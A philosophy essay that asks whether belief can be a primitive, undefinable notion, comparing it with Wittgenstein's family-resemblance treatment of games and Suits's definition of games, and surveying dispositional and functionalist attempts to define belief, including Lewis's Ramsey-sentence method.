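# Can belief be a primitive notion? Recognising beliefs without defining them

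## What it would mean for belief to be primitive

Belief, in the sense that concerns philosophers, is the attitude of taking something to be true, such as that snow is white or that the shop round the corner is open. Almost any explanation of what somebody did involves the notion of belief. For example, a man runs because he wants to catch the bus and believes that it is about to leave. Philosophers who set out to define knowledge have usually made belief part of the definition, and have often put off asking what belief itself is. Strawson (1992), in *Analysis and Metaphysics*, describes the analyst of knowledge as quite content to leave that question as "a problem for another day or another chapter".

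One can look for a definition of belief, or one can hold that belief is primitive, a notion that people apply well without a definition, roughly as they pick out games without being able to say what all games share. Whether belief could be primitive depends a good deal on what "primitive" means, and philosophers and psychologists use the word for several different claims.

### Belief as an attitude to a proposition

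In everyday English, "I believe" often signals doubt ("I believe the train leaves at six"), and sometimes a conviction close to faith. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes the same double use in Urdu and Swahili. Philosophers use "believe" without either suggestion. In this sense, a person who sees a mug on the desk believes that there is a mug on the desk, probably without reflecting on it.

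What a person believes is a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence says, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. Likewise, Galileo, who spoke Italian, and an English speaker today can both believe that the earth moves. People can also take other attitudes to a proposition. If it may rain on Saturday, a farmer might hope that it will, a bride might fear that it will, and a forecaster might believe that it will. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes, and report them using a subject, a verb for the attitude, and a "that" clause for the proposition. Asking what belief is therefore means asking what makes the forecaster's attitude a belief and the farmer's a hope.

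Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, who founded this way of talking, took attitudes to be relations between a person and a proposition, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains. Calling belief a relation leaves open whether it is primitive. Being taller than someone is also a relation, and it consists entirely in the two people's heights. Believing might likewise consist in something else.

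A person also goes on believing things while thinking of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. His belief is *occurrent* when he is actively thinking it. The rest of the time, even when he is asleep, he still believes it, and philosophers call the belief *dispositional* or *standing*. Some beliefs may never have been occurrent. Anyone who knows that there are eight planets presumably believes that there are fewer than eleven, without ever having considered the matter.

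An account of belief has to cover all of this. Belief cannot simply be a feeling of conviction, because Harry has no such feeling about ties while he is asleep. At most, belief could be a readiness to have that feeling.

### Conditions, and conditions that explain something

The traditional way to define something is to give its necessary and sufficient conditions. A triangle is a closed flat figure with exactly three straight sides. Each part of this definition is necessary, because a figure that lacks it is not a triangle. No part is sufficient alone; a square, for example, is closed and flat. Being a closed flat figure with three equal straight sides is sufficient for being a triangle but not necessary, because many triangles have unequal sides. Together, the parts of the definition are necessary and sufficient, since every triangle meets them and nothing else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia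 of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives an example outside geometry, the old definition of a Cockney, for whom birth within the sound of Bow Bells is both necessary and sufficient.

A plausible necessary condition for belief is easy to find. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world. If a forecaster believes it will rain on Saturday and a farmer hopes it will, a dry Saturday shows that the forecaster's belief was mistaken, while the farmer is only disappointed. But suspicions and expectations are also supposed to fit the world, so this condition is not sufficient.

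Conditions can be necessary and sufficient without explaining anything. Being a state of believing, for example, is necessary and sufficient for being a belief, but only someone who can already tell beliefs from other mental states could use that condition to sort them. By contrast, somebody who has never met the word "triangle" can use its definition to count sides and sort figures. Conditions are *informative* when a person can understand and apply them without already using the notion they are meant to define.

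Some circular definitions are harder to spot. "To believe something is to be convinced of it" only replaces "believe" with a near-synonym. The gloss at the head of this section, taking something to be true, may also be circular, because taking it to be true that snow is white seems to be just believing that snow is white. The gloss helps a reader see which attitude is meant, but that reader probably already had the notion of believing.

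A *reductive analysis* explains a notion wholly in terms of more basic ones, so it must do more than avoid circularity. Cassam (2009), in *What is Knowledge?*, gives a usable test: one concept is more basic than another if a person can grasp the first without the second but not the second without the first. People who analyse knowledge as a kind of true belief generally assume that belief is more basic than knowledge in this sense.

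Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, argues that a necessary condition for a concept cannot always be turned into an analysis by adding an independent condition. Being coloured is necessary for being red, but the only conditions that can be added to it to give exactly the red things are ones such as "being red" and "being red if coloured". The second works because whatever is coloured, and is red if coloured, is red, although it uses the word "red". Likewise, the fact that beliefs are supposed to fit the world does not guarantee that adding an independent condition will define belief. Williamson adds that not every concept can be analysed in more basic terms, since that would lead to an infinite regress. That is right, but it shows only that some concepts cannot be analysed in this way, and gives no reason to think that belief is one of them.

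Cassam is not persuaded by the comparison with red. Red is the standard example of a simple concept, and defenders of analysis since John Locke have claimed only that complex concepts can be analysed. Belief does not seem simple. It is connected to truth, evidence, desire and action, and someone who understood none of these would not understand belief.

Strawson can reply that an irreducible concept need not be simple. Understanding it may require tracing its connections with other concepts, and understanding those may in turn require the original concept. Strawson pictures a network in which tracing these connections may lead back to the starting point, which does no harm if the circle is wide enough to teach us something. This sort of account is an *elucidation*. Davidson (1996), in *The Folly of Trying to Define Truth*, similarly argues that truth cannot be defined, but that we can still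 say revealing things about it by relating it to belief, desire, cause and action.

We can give up on defining belief and still have something to say about it, but this has drawbacks. Cassam complains that talk of tracing connections is vague and metaphorical until somebody says what the links are and what one learns from them. Strawson concedes that some circles are too small and that philosophers go round them without noticing. There is no general test for when a circle is too small, so Strawson leaves it to judgement, whereas a single good counterexample can refute a definition.

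### Four claims under one word

A person who calls belief primitive may be claiming any of these:

- The concept of belief has no informative definition.
- Believing is a basic relation in the world, one that does not consist in any other facts.
- Some particular theory uses "believes" as an undefined term.
- The concept of belief comes early in a child's development.

The four claims are about different things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns against confusing the concept of belief with the mental state of belief, a warning that applies especially to the first two. Any of the four can be true while the others are false, which is easiest to see in examples other than belief.

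Modern chemistry might define gold as the element with atomic number 79, an example used in *Precis of the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2011). A Roman goldsmith had the concept of gold without knowing about atomic numbers, so Williamson treats "gold" and "the element with atomic number 79" as two concepts of the same substance. The goldsmith's concept may well have had no definition, and he may simply have recognised gold when he saw it. That would not make gold a basic ingredient of the universe, since gold consists of atoms with 79 protons. Nor is "gold" an undefined term in chemistry, or one of an infant's first ideas. Belief could be similar. Psychologists might one day find out exactly what believing consists in, and the everyday concept might still have no definition.

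Electric charge shows the reverse, because it can be defined even though it may be a basic property of the world. A textbook can informatively tell a beginner that charge is the property that makes two electrons push each other apart. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor imagining the day when physicists complete their list of the "ultimate and irreducible properties of things". Spin and charge will perhaps be on it, but Fodor was sure that "aboutness", the feature by which a belief is about the earth or about ties, would not. Yet Fodor also held that most concepts expressed by a single word have no definition, which would presumably include "believe". So at least one philosopher had reason to call belief primitive as a concept and to deny that it is primitive as a part of the world.

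The claim that believing is basic in the world is therefore much the stronger of the two. If it is true, believing can still depend on other facts, so that what people believe could not differ unless something else did. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience. But believing cannot just be those other facts under another name, in the way that being taller than someone is a matter of the two people's heights.

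A term may be undefined in a theory only because of where the theorist chose to start. A tax law could set rates for bachelors without defining "bachelor", even though the word has a dictionary definition, bachelorhood is hardly a basic feature of reality, and two-year-olds don't have the concept. Formal theories of belief often make choices of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, they commonly begin by assuming a relation between a believer at a time and an object of belief. Many of them use degrees of belief, which are numbers from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for certainty. A theorist who starts with these numbers can define being more confident of rain than of snow as having a higher number for rain. Stefánsson (2016), in *What Is 'Real' in Probabilism?*, instead takes the comparison, rather than the numbers, to be primitive.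 But Stefánsson also says that comparative beliefs are psychologically real. That is a claim about minds, so no choice of starting point could establish it.

Concepts learned early in childhood can have definitions. A toddler may pick up "puppy" as early as "dog", and a puppy is by definition a young dog. It is also a mistake to suppose that a concept without a definition must be innate, though this view has had more serious defenders, including Fodor. As Carey (2014) sets it out in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, the argument for this view assumes that all learning consists in confirming hypotheses, and that learners can frame hypotheses about a new concept only by combining concepts they already have. Most single-word concepts, including "dog" and "cancer", are not combinations of others, so on this argument nobody could frame the hypotheses needed to learn them,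 and they must be innate.

Carey accepts that most such concepts have no definition in terms of innate ones, and rejects both assumptions about learning. An animal that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food learns to avoid it from that one experience, without weighing hypotheses. Carey recognises that food aversions are very different from concepts, but the case is enough to refute the premise that *all* learning is hypothesis-testing. Margolis and Laurence, in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree that people can learn new primitive concepts, and think there are more ways of doing it than Carey allows. People can also learn a word before the terms that define it, as they learn "gold" years before "element" and "atomic number". Finding that children understand belief at two, or not until ten, would not show whether belief has a definition.

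### The positions, and what games could support

Philosophers hold four competing views of belief. The first is that belief can be defined, and philosophers have most often tried to define it by its typical causes and effects, an approach called functionalism. The second, interpretationism, is that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it, so beliefs are what a skilled interpreter would find. The third is that believing is an irreducible relation between a thinker and a proposition. The fourth is that belief should be explained in terms of knowledge, whereas the usual analyses explain knowledge in terms of belief.

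Only the view that believing is irreducible is a claim about what is basic in the world, and the comparison with games cannot support it. Chess, tag and patience may share no single feature, only the overlapping similarities that Ludwig Wittgenstein called family resemblance. Nobody concludes from this that being a game is a basic feature of reality, as charge is. A game of chess consists in people, pieces, rules and moves, whether or not anyone can define "game". Nor does it matter when children learn the word or which theories leave it undefined.

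The comparison with games could support the claim about the concept, that people can have the notion of belief and apply it well although it has no informative definition. But it does so only if games really lack a definition, and people's inability to produce one on request is weak evidence of that. Most people who can tell a sonnet from a limerick by ear would struggle to state the rules for either, though both have rules.

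## Games: recognised without a definition, and then defined

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), published after his death, Ludwig Wittgenstein briefly discusses games to answer an objection. Earlier in the book he describes several simple uses of language, such as a builder calling for stones, and names them "language-games". In §65 an imaginary critic objects that he has never said what makes all these activities language. Wittgenstein admits this, and replies that no one thing leads us to use the word "language" for all of them, but that they are related to one another in many different ways. He then uses games to show how this could be so.

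### Wittgenstein's survey

In §66 Wittgenstein tells the reader to look and see whether games have something in common, rather than insist that they *must* because they share a name. Many games have a winner and a loser, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Many involve competition between players, but patience has only one player. Chess and tennis take very different skills, and other games depend on luck. Singing and dancing games are entertaining but have few of the other features. As we pass from one group of games to the next, some similarities disappear and others appear.

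Wittgenstein calls these similarities "family resemblances". One member of a family may have the grandmother's build and another her eyes, while a third walks like the second and has the temperament of the first. He also compares a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, even if none runs its whole length.

Someone might say that all games do have a property in common, that of having at least one of the features on the list. Wittgenstein answers that this is playing with words, since one could equally say that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres. In §68 he adds that the list is not closed. No one has settled in advance what will count as a game, although we could draw a boundary if we wanted one. The rules for using the word do not cover everything, just as the rules of tennis do not say how high a player may throw the ball.

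We may want a boundary for a particular purpose. A council that licenses gaming halls needs to say what it is licensing, and a psychologist might fix a meaning for "belief" in one experiment. In Wittgenstein's own example, somebody can define a pace as 75 centimetres, but people could already use paces as an inexact measure of fields before that.

### Knowing what a game is

According to §69, we teach the word "game" by describing some games and perhaps adding "This and similar things are called 'games'". In §71 Wittgenstein says the learner has only to go on and use these examples in a certain way. He denies that this is a second-best method, or that the teacher has a common feature in mind which the learner must guess. Sometimes a learner does have to find a common feature, as when someone points to several multicoloured pictures and says that the colour in all of them is yellow ochre.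 But teaching "game" is more like telling a person in a city square to "stay roughly here", with a wave of the hand, which is a perfectly good instruction even if the speaker has no exact boundary in mind.

A note beside §70 makes the same point with an example. Somebody asks me to show the children a game, and I teach them to gamble with dice. He says, "I didn't mean that sort of game." He is right, but he need not have thought of dice and ruled them out when he made the request.

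In §75 Wittgenstein asks what it is to know what a game is and be unable to say it. He suggests that the explanations we can give already express everything we know, and that we don't also carry an unformulated definition that we would recognise if somebody put it into words. We can describe games, invent others like them, and say of some activity that we would hardly call it a game. In §78 he points out that it would be odd to know the height of Mont Blanc and be unable to say it, but not odd to know how a clarinet sounds and be unable to say that.

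The survey is good evidence that the features people think of first are not shared by all games. It cannot show that no feature is, because Wittgenstein checks only a handful, most of which an onlooker could see. The suggestion in §75 does not settle the matter either, since it is a rhetorical question. In §76 he adds that if someone drew a sharp boundary round games, he could not accept it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. That may be true of him, but people sometimes meet a definition and feel that it puts into words what they had been going by. Whether their skill in sorting implies that there is such a pattern to state is a question for later.

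### Suits's definition

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits remarks that Wittgenstein's look at games was "fleeting" because he had already decided that they were indefinable. Juul quotes the remark in *Ring a Ring o’ Roses as a Game* and adds that it is easy to find features that all Wittgenstein's examples share, such as being socially defined activities that people take part in. Weddings have this feature too, so it is at most a necessary condition for being a game. Suits wanted conditions that were also jointly sufficient.

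Suits had already explained the book's definition part by part in *The Elements of Sport* (1973). Strictly, it defines *playing* a game, and it has four elements.

The first is a goal that a person could describe and achieve without the game. Suits calls this the pre-lusory goal, from *ludus*, the Latin for game. In a race, it is crossing the line ahead of the other runners. This differs from winning, because a runner could cross first by cutting across the infield.

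The second element is the means that players may use to reach the goal. A boxer wants the opponent on the floor for a count of ten. Shooting him would achieve that, but it would not win the match.

Suits next describes constitutive rules, which make the game what it is. They forbid the most efficient means of reaching the goal. Players learning a hard game may agree to relax some of these rules, but if they allow every means, there is no game left. Advice such as "keep your eye on the ball" is a different sort of rule, and someone who ignores it plays badly but is still playing the game.

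The last element is the player's attitude to the rules. People often avoid an efficient method because it is dangerous or expensive, but players avoid it just because doing so makes the activity possible. Suits illustrates this with Smith, who knows nothing about games and wants to travel from A to C to hear a concert. An official tells him there is a rule against going through B, which is the quickest way. Smith asks Jones, who is making the same journey, to sign a petition against the rule, and Jones refuses. Jones has no particular interest in being at C. He is racing Robinson to get there from A without going through B. Smith takes the same route under the same rule, but he is not in a race.

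Hurka and Tasioulas accept the definition in *Games and the Good* and give another example of why the attitude matters. A farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine is using an inefficient method to reach a goal, but he is not playing a game, because he would much rather have the machine.

Golf has all four parts. The goal is to get a ball into a hole in the ground. The easiest way would be to carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in, but the rules forbid that and require the golfer to hit it with clubs from wherever it lies. The golfer accepts these rules because there is no other way to play golf. In Suits's short version of the definition, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

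These conditions are informative, since Suits explains his technical terms without using the notion of a game, and Smith could learn the definition and then use it to identify games. The definition also fits some of the cases Wittgenstein used to argue that games have no common feature. Patience has no opponent, but it does have a goal, to get the cards into order. A player could do this in a minute by sorting the pack, but the rules forbid that.

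### Harder cases

Even a professional who doesn't care about the game at all can fit the definition. Hurka and Tasioulas imagine a golfer who plays only to make money. He accepts the rules in order to play golf, and plays golf in order to be paid. The definition requires only the first of these, so he counts as playing a game. An older definition of sport by the philosopher Hastings Rashdall, as overcoming difficulties simply for the sake of overcoming them, would imply that he is not playing golf, which is absurd. Suits had allowed for such players by setting aside a player's other aims, such as winning a cash prize.

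In ring-a-ring-a-roses, children hold hands, walk round in a circle singing, and fall down at the end of the song. Elizabeth Anscombe's translation of Wittgenstein names this game where the later edition has "singing and dancing games". The children play in order to sing and circle, and these are not obstacles to a goal of being on the floor, so Suits's definition seems to exclude the game. A defender of Suits will probably say that it is really a dance with words, which children call a game because they do it at playtime. That is a reasonable reply in one case, but if we give it for every apparent counterexample, nothing could show that the definition is wrong.

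Make-believe is a less clear case. Suppose two children spend an afternoon pretending that the sofa is a ship. They don't seem to be aiming at a particular outcome or ruling out quicker ways to reach one. A defender of the definition might answer that their goal is to keep the story going, and that they refuse to follow a script even though that would be the easiest way to do it. This fits some games of cops and robbers, in which children object if somebody decides the plot beforehand, but it is a strained description of a three-year-old feeding soup to a toy bear.

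The child with the ball falls in between. If she is trying to catch it ten times in a row while standing behind a line, she is playing a game on Suits's account. If she is just throwing it, it is hard to find a rule she accepts. In §83 Wittgenstein imagines people in a field who start various ball games, leave some unfinished, throw the ball about aimlessly and chase one another. An observer then says that they have been playing a ball game the whole time and following definite rules at every throw. The observer is plainly inventing the rules, and anyone who wants the definition to cover every child playing with a ball risks doing the same.

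Suits himself says that games of pure chance only "almost conform" to his definition. Hurka and Tasioulas think that a few counterexamples would not matter much, so long as the definition picks out something unified, interesting and close to what we mean by "game". They are right for their purpose, which is to explain why excellence in games is valuable, since a theory of golf and chess need not cover the teddy bear. But a close definition does not show that the ordinary concept has necessary and sufficient conditions. Wittgenstein allowed for such definitions in §76, where he says that someone who draws a sharp boundary has a concept akin to his, but not the same one.

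### Is resemblance enough?

In *Against Family Resemblance*, McGinn thinks that Suits has refuted Wittgenstein, and that the concept of family resemblance was hopeless from the start. Everything resembles everything else in some respect, so resemblance alone cannot decide what a word applies to. Golf is a game, and hitting stones with sticks to clear a patch of land is not, though the two look alike. McGinn quotes a similar example from Suits, that if family resemblance were why we call things games, it would be puzzling that we don't call it a game when a policeman chases a robber.

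Ben-Yami (2015) answers this sort of example in *Vagueness and Family Resemblance*. War has winners and losers, strategy and skill, yet nobody concludes that war is a game, because we learn "game" along with "war" and "quarrel", as words for different things, and the contrast limits what each word applies to. This helps, but it doesn't explain why we draw the contrast where we do.

Others reply that only *relevant* similarities count. Al Zoubi (2016), in *Wittgenstein and Family Concepts*, is sympathetic to Wittgenstein but points out that this is not enough either. Winning and losing seems to be a relevant similarity between games, but we also win and lose battles and competitions for jobs, which are not games. Something else has to explain which similarities matter, and Al Zoubi considers two candidates, the psychology of how people categorise and the interests that speakers of a language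 share. Either could be right, but in both cases resemblances do not fully explain why something is a game, so McGinn's objection succeeds on this point.

Suits's definition does not necessarily refute Wittgenstein. Sandis (2021), in *Family Games*, agrees with Suits and other critics that the customary talk of "family resemblance concepts" is flawed, but disagrees about what the flaw is. Much depends on what Wittgenstein was claiming. According to Hommen (2025), in *Family resemblance and the problem of universals*, Wittgenstein was mainly asking what people need to know to understand a general word, and he answered that they need not know a definition. Hommen notes that Wittgenstein accepted that some words have definitions. On this reading, Suits could be right about games without refuting anything Wittgenstein cared about.

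Ben-Yami goes further, and takes Wittgenstein to hold that even if games had a common feature, it would be irrelevant to how we use the word and therefore to its meaning. This seems too strong. The Roman goldsmith could recognise gold without knowing its atomic number, but the atomic number explains why yellowness, heaviness and softness kept turning up together in one metal. Unnecessary obstacles might similarly explain why competition, skill, suspense and odd little rules so often go together in games. The definition would then help explain how people use the word, even if they had never thought about obstacles.

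Recognition does seem to have come first. People could tell games from other activities for thousands of years before Suits offered his definition, and children still learn to do so without reading him. We even use this ability to check the definition, since ring-a-ring-a-roses poses a problem for it only if we already think ring-a-ring-a-roses is a game. So people can recognise games without having a definition of them, but that is no reason to think that none exists.

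### Better and worse examples

Psychologists have tested the idea of family resemblance on everyday categories. Eleanor Rosch later wrote that she had decided to follow Wittgenstein's instruction to look and see. In *Family Resemblances* (1975), Rosch and Carolyn Mervis asked people to list the features of items in categories such as furniture, and compared the lists with ratings of how good an example of the category each item was. The members of a category had many overlapping features but few, if any, that were common to all of them. People rated the members that shared the most features with others as the best examples, so a chair, for instance, is a better example of furniture than a lamp.

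This is evidence that people notice and use overlapping similarities. It also begins to answer McGinn, because similarity to the typical members of a category is much rarer than similarity to some member in some respect. It is weaker evidence about whether the categories have definitions. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983), Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman tried the same sort of rating task on concepts that everybody agrees have definitions, such as "odd number". People rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though an odd number is a whole number that does not divide evenly by two, and 3 meets that condition no better than 447 does.

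People will grade examples as more or less typical whether or not the concept has a definition, so their ratings don't show which kind of concept it is. Ben-Yami, who defends Wittgenstein, agrees. Four may be a more typical even number than 17,101,962, but typical examples have no part in explaining what an even number is. He says that to find out whether a word stands for a family of cases, we should look at whether examples are an essential part of how people explain it. This is closer to what Wittgenstein was talking about, but it is still a test of how people explain a word, and people explain "gold" by pointing at rings even though gold has a definition.

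### Structure without a definition

McGinn makes a point that also bears on whether belief is primitive. If Suits is wrong and "game" has no definition, Wittgenstein moves straight to family resemblance. McGinn asks why we shouldn't say instead that the concept is primitive, and that what games have in common is that they are all games. Lines can be straight, curved, squiggly or closed, and it is hard to find any one such feature that they all share. Yet nobody thinks "line" is a family resemblance concept. It seems more natural to say that we cannot define it in other terms.

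A family resemblance concept and McGinn's "line" would both count as primitive if "primitive" only means having no informative definition, but they are quite different. If games form a family, we can tell a person who doesn't know what games are about their typical features, which games have which, why patience is a game even though it has no opponent, and what is doubtful about a borderline case. Smith would learn a lot from this, although it doesn't add up to necessary and sufficient conditions. If "game" is primitive in McGinn's way, the only condition that covers every case is the circular one of being a game.

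Anyone who compares belief with games therefore has to say which of these they mean. If beliefs form a family, it should be possible to describe their resemblances, which are probably feeling sure, being ready to say so, acting accordingly, and being surprised to turn out wrong. Harry still believes that plaid ties are hideous when he is asleep. He shows none of these resemblances then, though he would show most of them if somebody woke him and handed him a plaid tie.

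## Attempts to define belief

One way to try to define belief is to start with how a believer would respond to various situations. Harry's belief that plaid ties are hideous, for example, seems to have a lot to do with what he would say, do and feel if somebody handed him one. If we could describe all such responses without using the notion of belief, we would have informative conditions for believing.

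### Saying yes

The simplest suggestion is that believing something is agreeing to a sentence that expresses it. McGinn, in *What is Belief?*, considers a version on which a person believes that sharks bite if and only if he assents to the sentence "Sharks bite". People still have beliefs while asleep, when they assent to nothing, so a readiness to assent would be a better condition. It correctly includes the forecaster, who is ready to agree that it will rain on Saturday, and excludes the farmer, who only hopes so. We can also usually find out whether someone meets the condition by asking.

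Belief can't be defined simply as assent to a sentence, because people can assent to sentences they don't believe. The owner of a beach hotel may assure his guests that the local sharks never bite when he believes that they do. Requiring the assent to be sincere makes the definition circular, since, as McGinn points out, assenting sincerely to a sentence means assenting to it while believing that it is true. Defining belief as assent to an inner sentence has the same problem, because the assent would count only if the person believed the inner sentence.

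Assent also depends on belief in a less obvious way, because the sentence has to *mean* that sharks bite. Chisholm (1957), in *Perceiving*, argues that we cannot say what people mean by their words without mentioning what they believe. Suppose we say that the word "Hund", as used by a German speaker called Karl, applies to whatever sort of thing he is willing to call "Hund". One day Karl mistakes a fox for a dog and calls it "Hund". By our rule, his word now applies to foxes. We could instead go by what Karl usually calls things, but if this is the only fox he has ever met, the new rule implies that his word for foxes, "Fuchs", does not apply to it. The obvious repair is to ask what Karl must *believe* about a thing before he will call it "Hund", but that uses the notion of belief again.

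Even if we could solve these problems, defining belief as assent to a sentence would exclude a dog that apparently believes its dinner is in the bowl, because a dog can't assent to a sentence.

### Betting and acting

McGinn associates the philosopher Frank Ramsey with the idea that to believe something is to be prepared to gamble on it, or more generally to rely on it when acting. Ramsey called a belief "a map by which we steer". This account covers both the dog, which can run to the bowl, and the hotel owner, who wouldn't swim in the bay for money, whatever he tells his guests. Betting also lets us measure how sure people are, since someone who is nearly certain will accept much worse odds than someone who is wavering.

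McGinn objects that defining belief as a readiness to act gets the explanation backwards. Swimmers avoid sharks because they believe that sharks bite, not the other way round. This objection is not decisive. A glass breaks because it is fragile, and fragility might still be just a readiness to break, if that readiness is a real state of the glass that has effects. McGinn also asks whether there could be purely theoretical beliefs, which have nothing to do with action. Belief in a theorem isn't one, since a mathematician can bet on it. The question needs a more extreme example, perhaps a thinker who can't act at all.

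Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, turned the idea into a definition in 1946, which Chisholm quotes and criticises. Roughly, a person believes a proposition if, when it matters, he acts in a way that would tend to satisfy his desires if the proposition were true, and would not if it were false. If Joe wants a beer and goes to the fridge, he believes there is beer in it, since going there will get him a beer only if there is some. This definition improves on a list of examples because it specifies, for any proposition, which actions go with believing it.

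In Chisholm's counterexample, people who want to survive a trip over Niagara Falls may correctly believe that the water at the bottom is deep, act on that belief, and still do something that is not at all a good way of surviving. Braithwaite's definition also has trouble with a woman who takes an umbrella because she believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry. She will also stay dry if it doesn't rain, so her action satisfies her desire whether or not her belief is true, and on Braithwaite's definition it doesn't go with the belief. Adding a desire to avoid carrying things for nothing doesn't solve the problem, because people who don't mind carrying umbrellas can also believe that it will rain.

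The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Braithwaite and Ruth Barcan Marcus as prominent defenders of the traditional dispositional view. On this view, to believe something is to be disposed to agree with it when asked, show surprise if it turns out false, accept what follows from it, and rely on it when making plans. Perhaps all of these amount to acting as though the proposition were true.

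### Chisholm's circle

The usual objection to this view is that people who believe it will rain take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and believe that an umbrella will help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but takes neither an umbrella nor a raincoat, because he enjoys singing in the rain. We can't define the belief as a disposition to take an umbrella, because Gene has the belief without the disposition. If we add the condition that the person wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep off rain, we have used belief to define belief. We can't define the desire first, because what people do when they want to stay dry depends on what they believe.

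The objection goes back at least to Chisholm, who gives the example of a man called Jones who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. We might try to define this expectation as a bodily state that meeting her would satisfy and missing her would upset. But Jones could meet his aunt and take her for someone else. He could go to the railway station thinking it is the bus terminal, and be surprised to find her there. Or he might not care about his aunt, and feel nothing either way. We can deal with each case by adding a condition, but the conditions are about what Jones perceives, believes, looks for and wants.

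These cases are more serious than ordinary counterexamples because each repair to the definition uses a notion of the same kind as the one we are trying to define. Still, they don't prove that belief is indefinable, and Chisholm doesn't say so. He thinks that some simple expectations in infants and animals might have a purely physical description, and he allows that somebody may yet define belief in terms of them.

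Later dispositionalists have mostly given up trying to break the circle. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, lists what we associate with the belief that there is beer in the fridge. A person with this belief will tend to say so when asked, go to the fridge for a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, feel surprised if there is none, and conclude that there is something in the fridge. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster a dispositional stereotype. We have a similar stereotype of hot-tempered people, who anger easily and take a long time to calm down. To have the belief is to fit its stereotype well enough, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Joe may be too stingy to offer a guest his beer, or even to admit that he has it, and still believe that it is there.

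Feelings and silent thoughts count too, not just behaviour, which helps account for believers who don't act. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", who have beliefs and desires about the weather but cannot act on them. They can still be surprised by a storm. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong might have had good reason to hide it, but could still condemn them silently.

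Schwitzgebel's list of dispositions for a belief mentions other beliefs and desires, and he grants Chisholm's point about this circularity. It is a problem only for someone who wants to replace all talk of belief with talk of something else. Schwitzgebel wants to know when we can say that a particular person believes a particular thing, which is a sensible aim but does not produce a definition of belief. He says that we can start the list but that it seems impossible to finish it without circularity. The shorter version in his *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) is plainly circular: to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in the manner characteristic of someone who believes it.

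Braithwaite offered conditions that all believers must meet, whereas Schwitzgebel offers a family of resemblances. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, describe Schwitzgebel as reviving the old view with a small change, but the change is large when it comes to defining belief.

### Defining belief and desire together

Chisholm's objection works against attempts to define belief first and desire afterwards, or the other way round. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, uses a technique of Ramsey's to define the two together. This is the strongest reply to Chisholm and the best argument that belief can be defined.

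Lewis explains the technique with a detective story. A detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, that X then fired three shots through the French windows, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names, and the detective doesn't explain them, but they can follow the story. X is whoever did the things that X does in it. X is identified partly by having met Z, and Z partly by having met X, yet nobody complains that this is circular. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum.

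Lewis suggests treating everyday psychology as a story of this kind, with "belief", "desire" and "pain" in place of X, Y and Z. A very short version might have three sentences:

1. Rain in front of a person's open eyes tends to cause the belief that it is raining.
2. A recent soaking tends to cause the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry together tend to cause a person to take an umbrella.

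There are two mental terms here. We can understand the rest (rain, eyes, soakings, umbrellas, causes) without the notions of belief and desire, at least if taking an umbrella just means picking it up and carrying it off. Now join the sentences together and put a variable in place of each mental term:

*There are states x and y such that rain in front of a person's open eyes tends to cause x, a recent soaking tends to cause y, and x and y together tend to cause a person to take an umbrella.*

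Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence of the theory. Write T(x, y) for everything after "such that", and read ∃ as "there is a". We can then define both mental terms:

- S believes that it is raining if and only if ∃x ∃y (T(x, y) and S is in x).
- S wants to stay dry if and only if ∃x ∃y (T(x, y) and S is in y).

Gene is in x but not in y, so he leaves his umbrella at home, but on this definition he still believes that it is raining. The definition does depend on there being a desire to stay dry, but it describes that desire, y, only as a state that soakings tend to cause and that, along with x, tends to make people take umbrellas. Somebody who had never heard of desires could understand this. It is like solving the equations a + b = 10 and a − b = 4. Neither equation is enough to find a or b, but together they give a = 7 and b = 3. *What Is Functionalism?* (Block, 2007), which defines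 pain in the same way, quotes the philosopher David Armstrong's remark that the concepts of purpose, perception and belief "must be introduced together or not at all".

We can include the other beliefs in Chisholm's circle in a longer theory. The belief that umbrellas keep off rain gets its own variable, and so does the desire to tell the truth. We can then bring back assent without the circularity of "sincere" by adding that someone who believes that it is raining and wants to tell the truth will tend to say yes when asked whether it is.

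So far we have defined only the belief that it is raining, and there are indefinitely many things to believe. Lewis replies that believing is one relation between people and propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers, so the theory can be general. For example, if a person believes that an action would have a certain result, wants that result, and has no stronger conflicting desire, they will typically intend to do the action. We can replace "believes" in this sentence with a variable for a relation.

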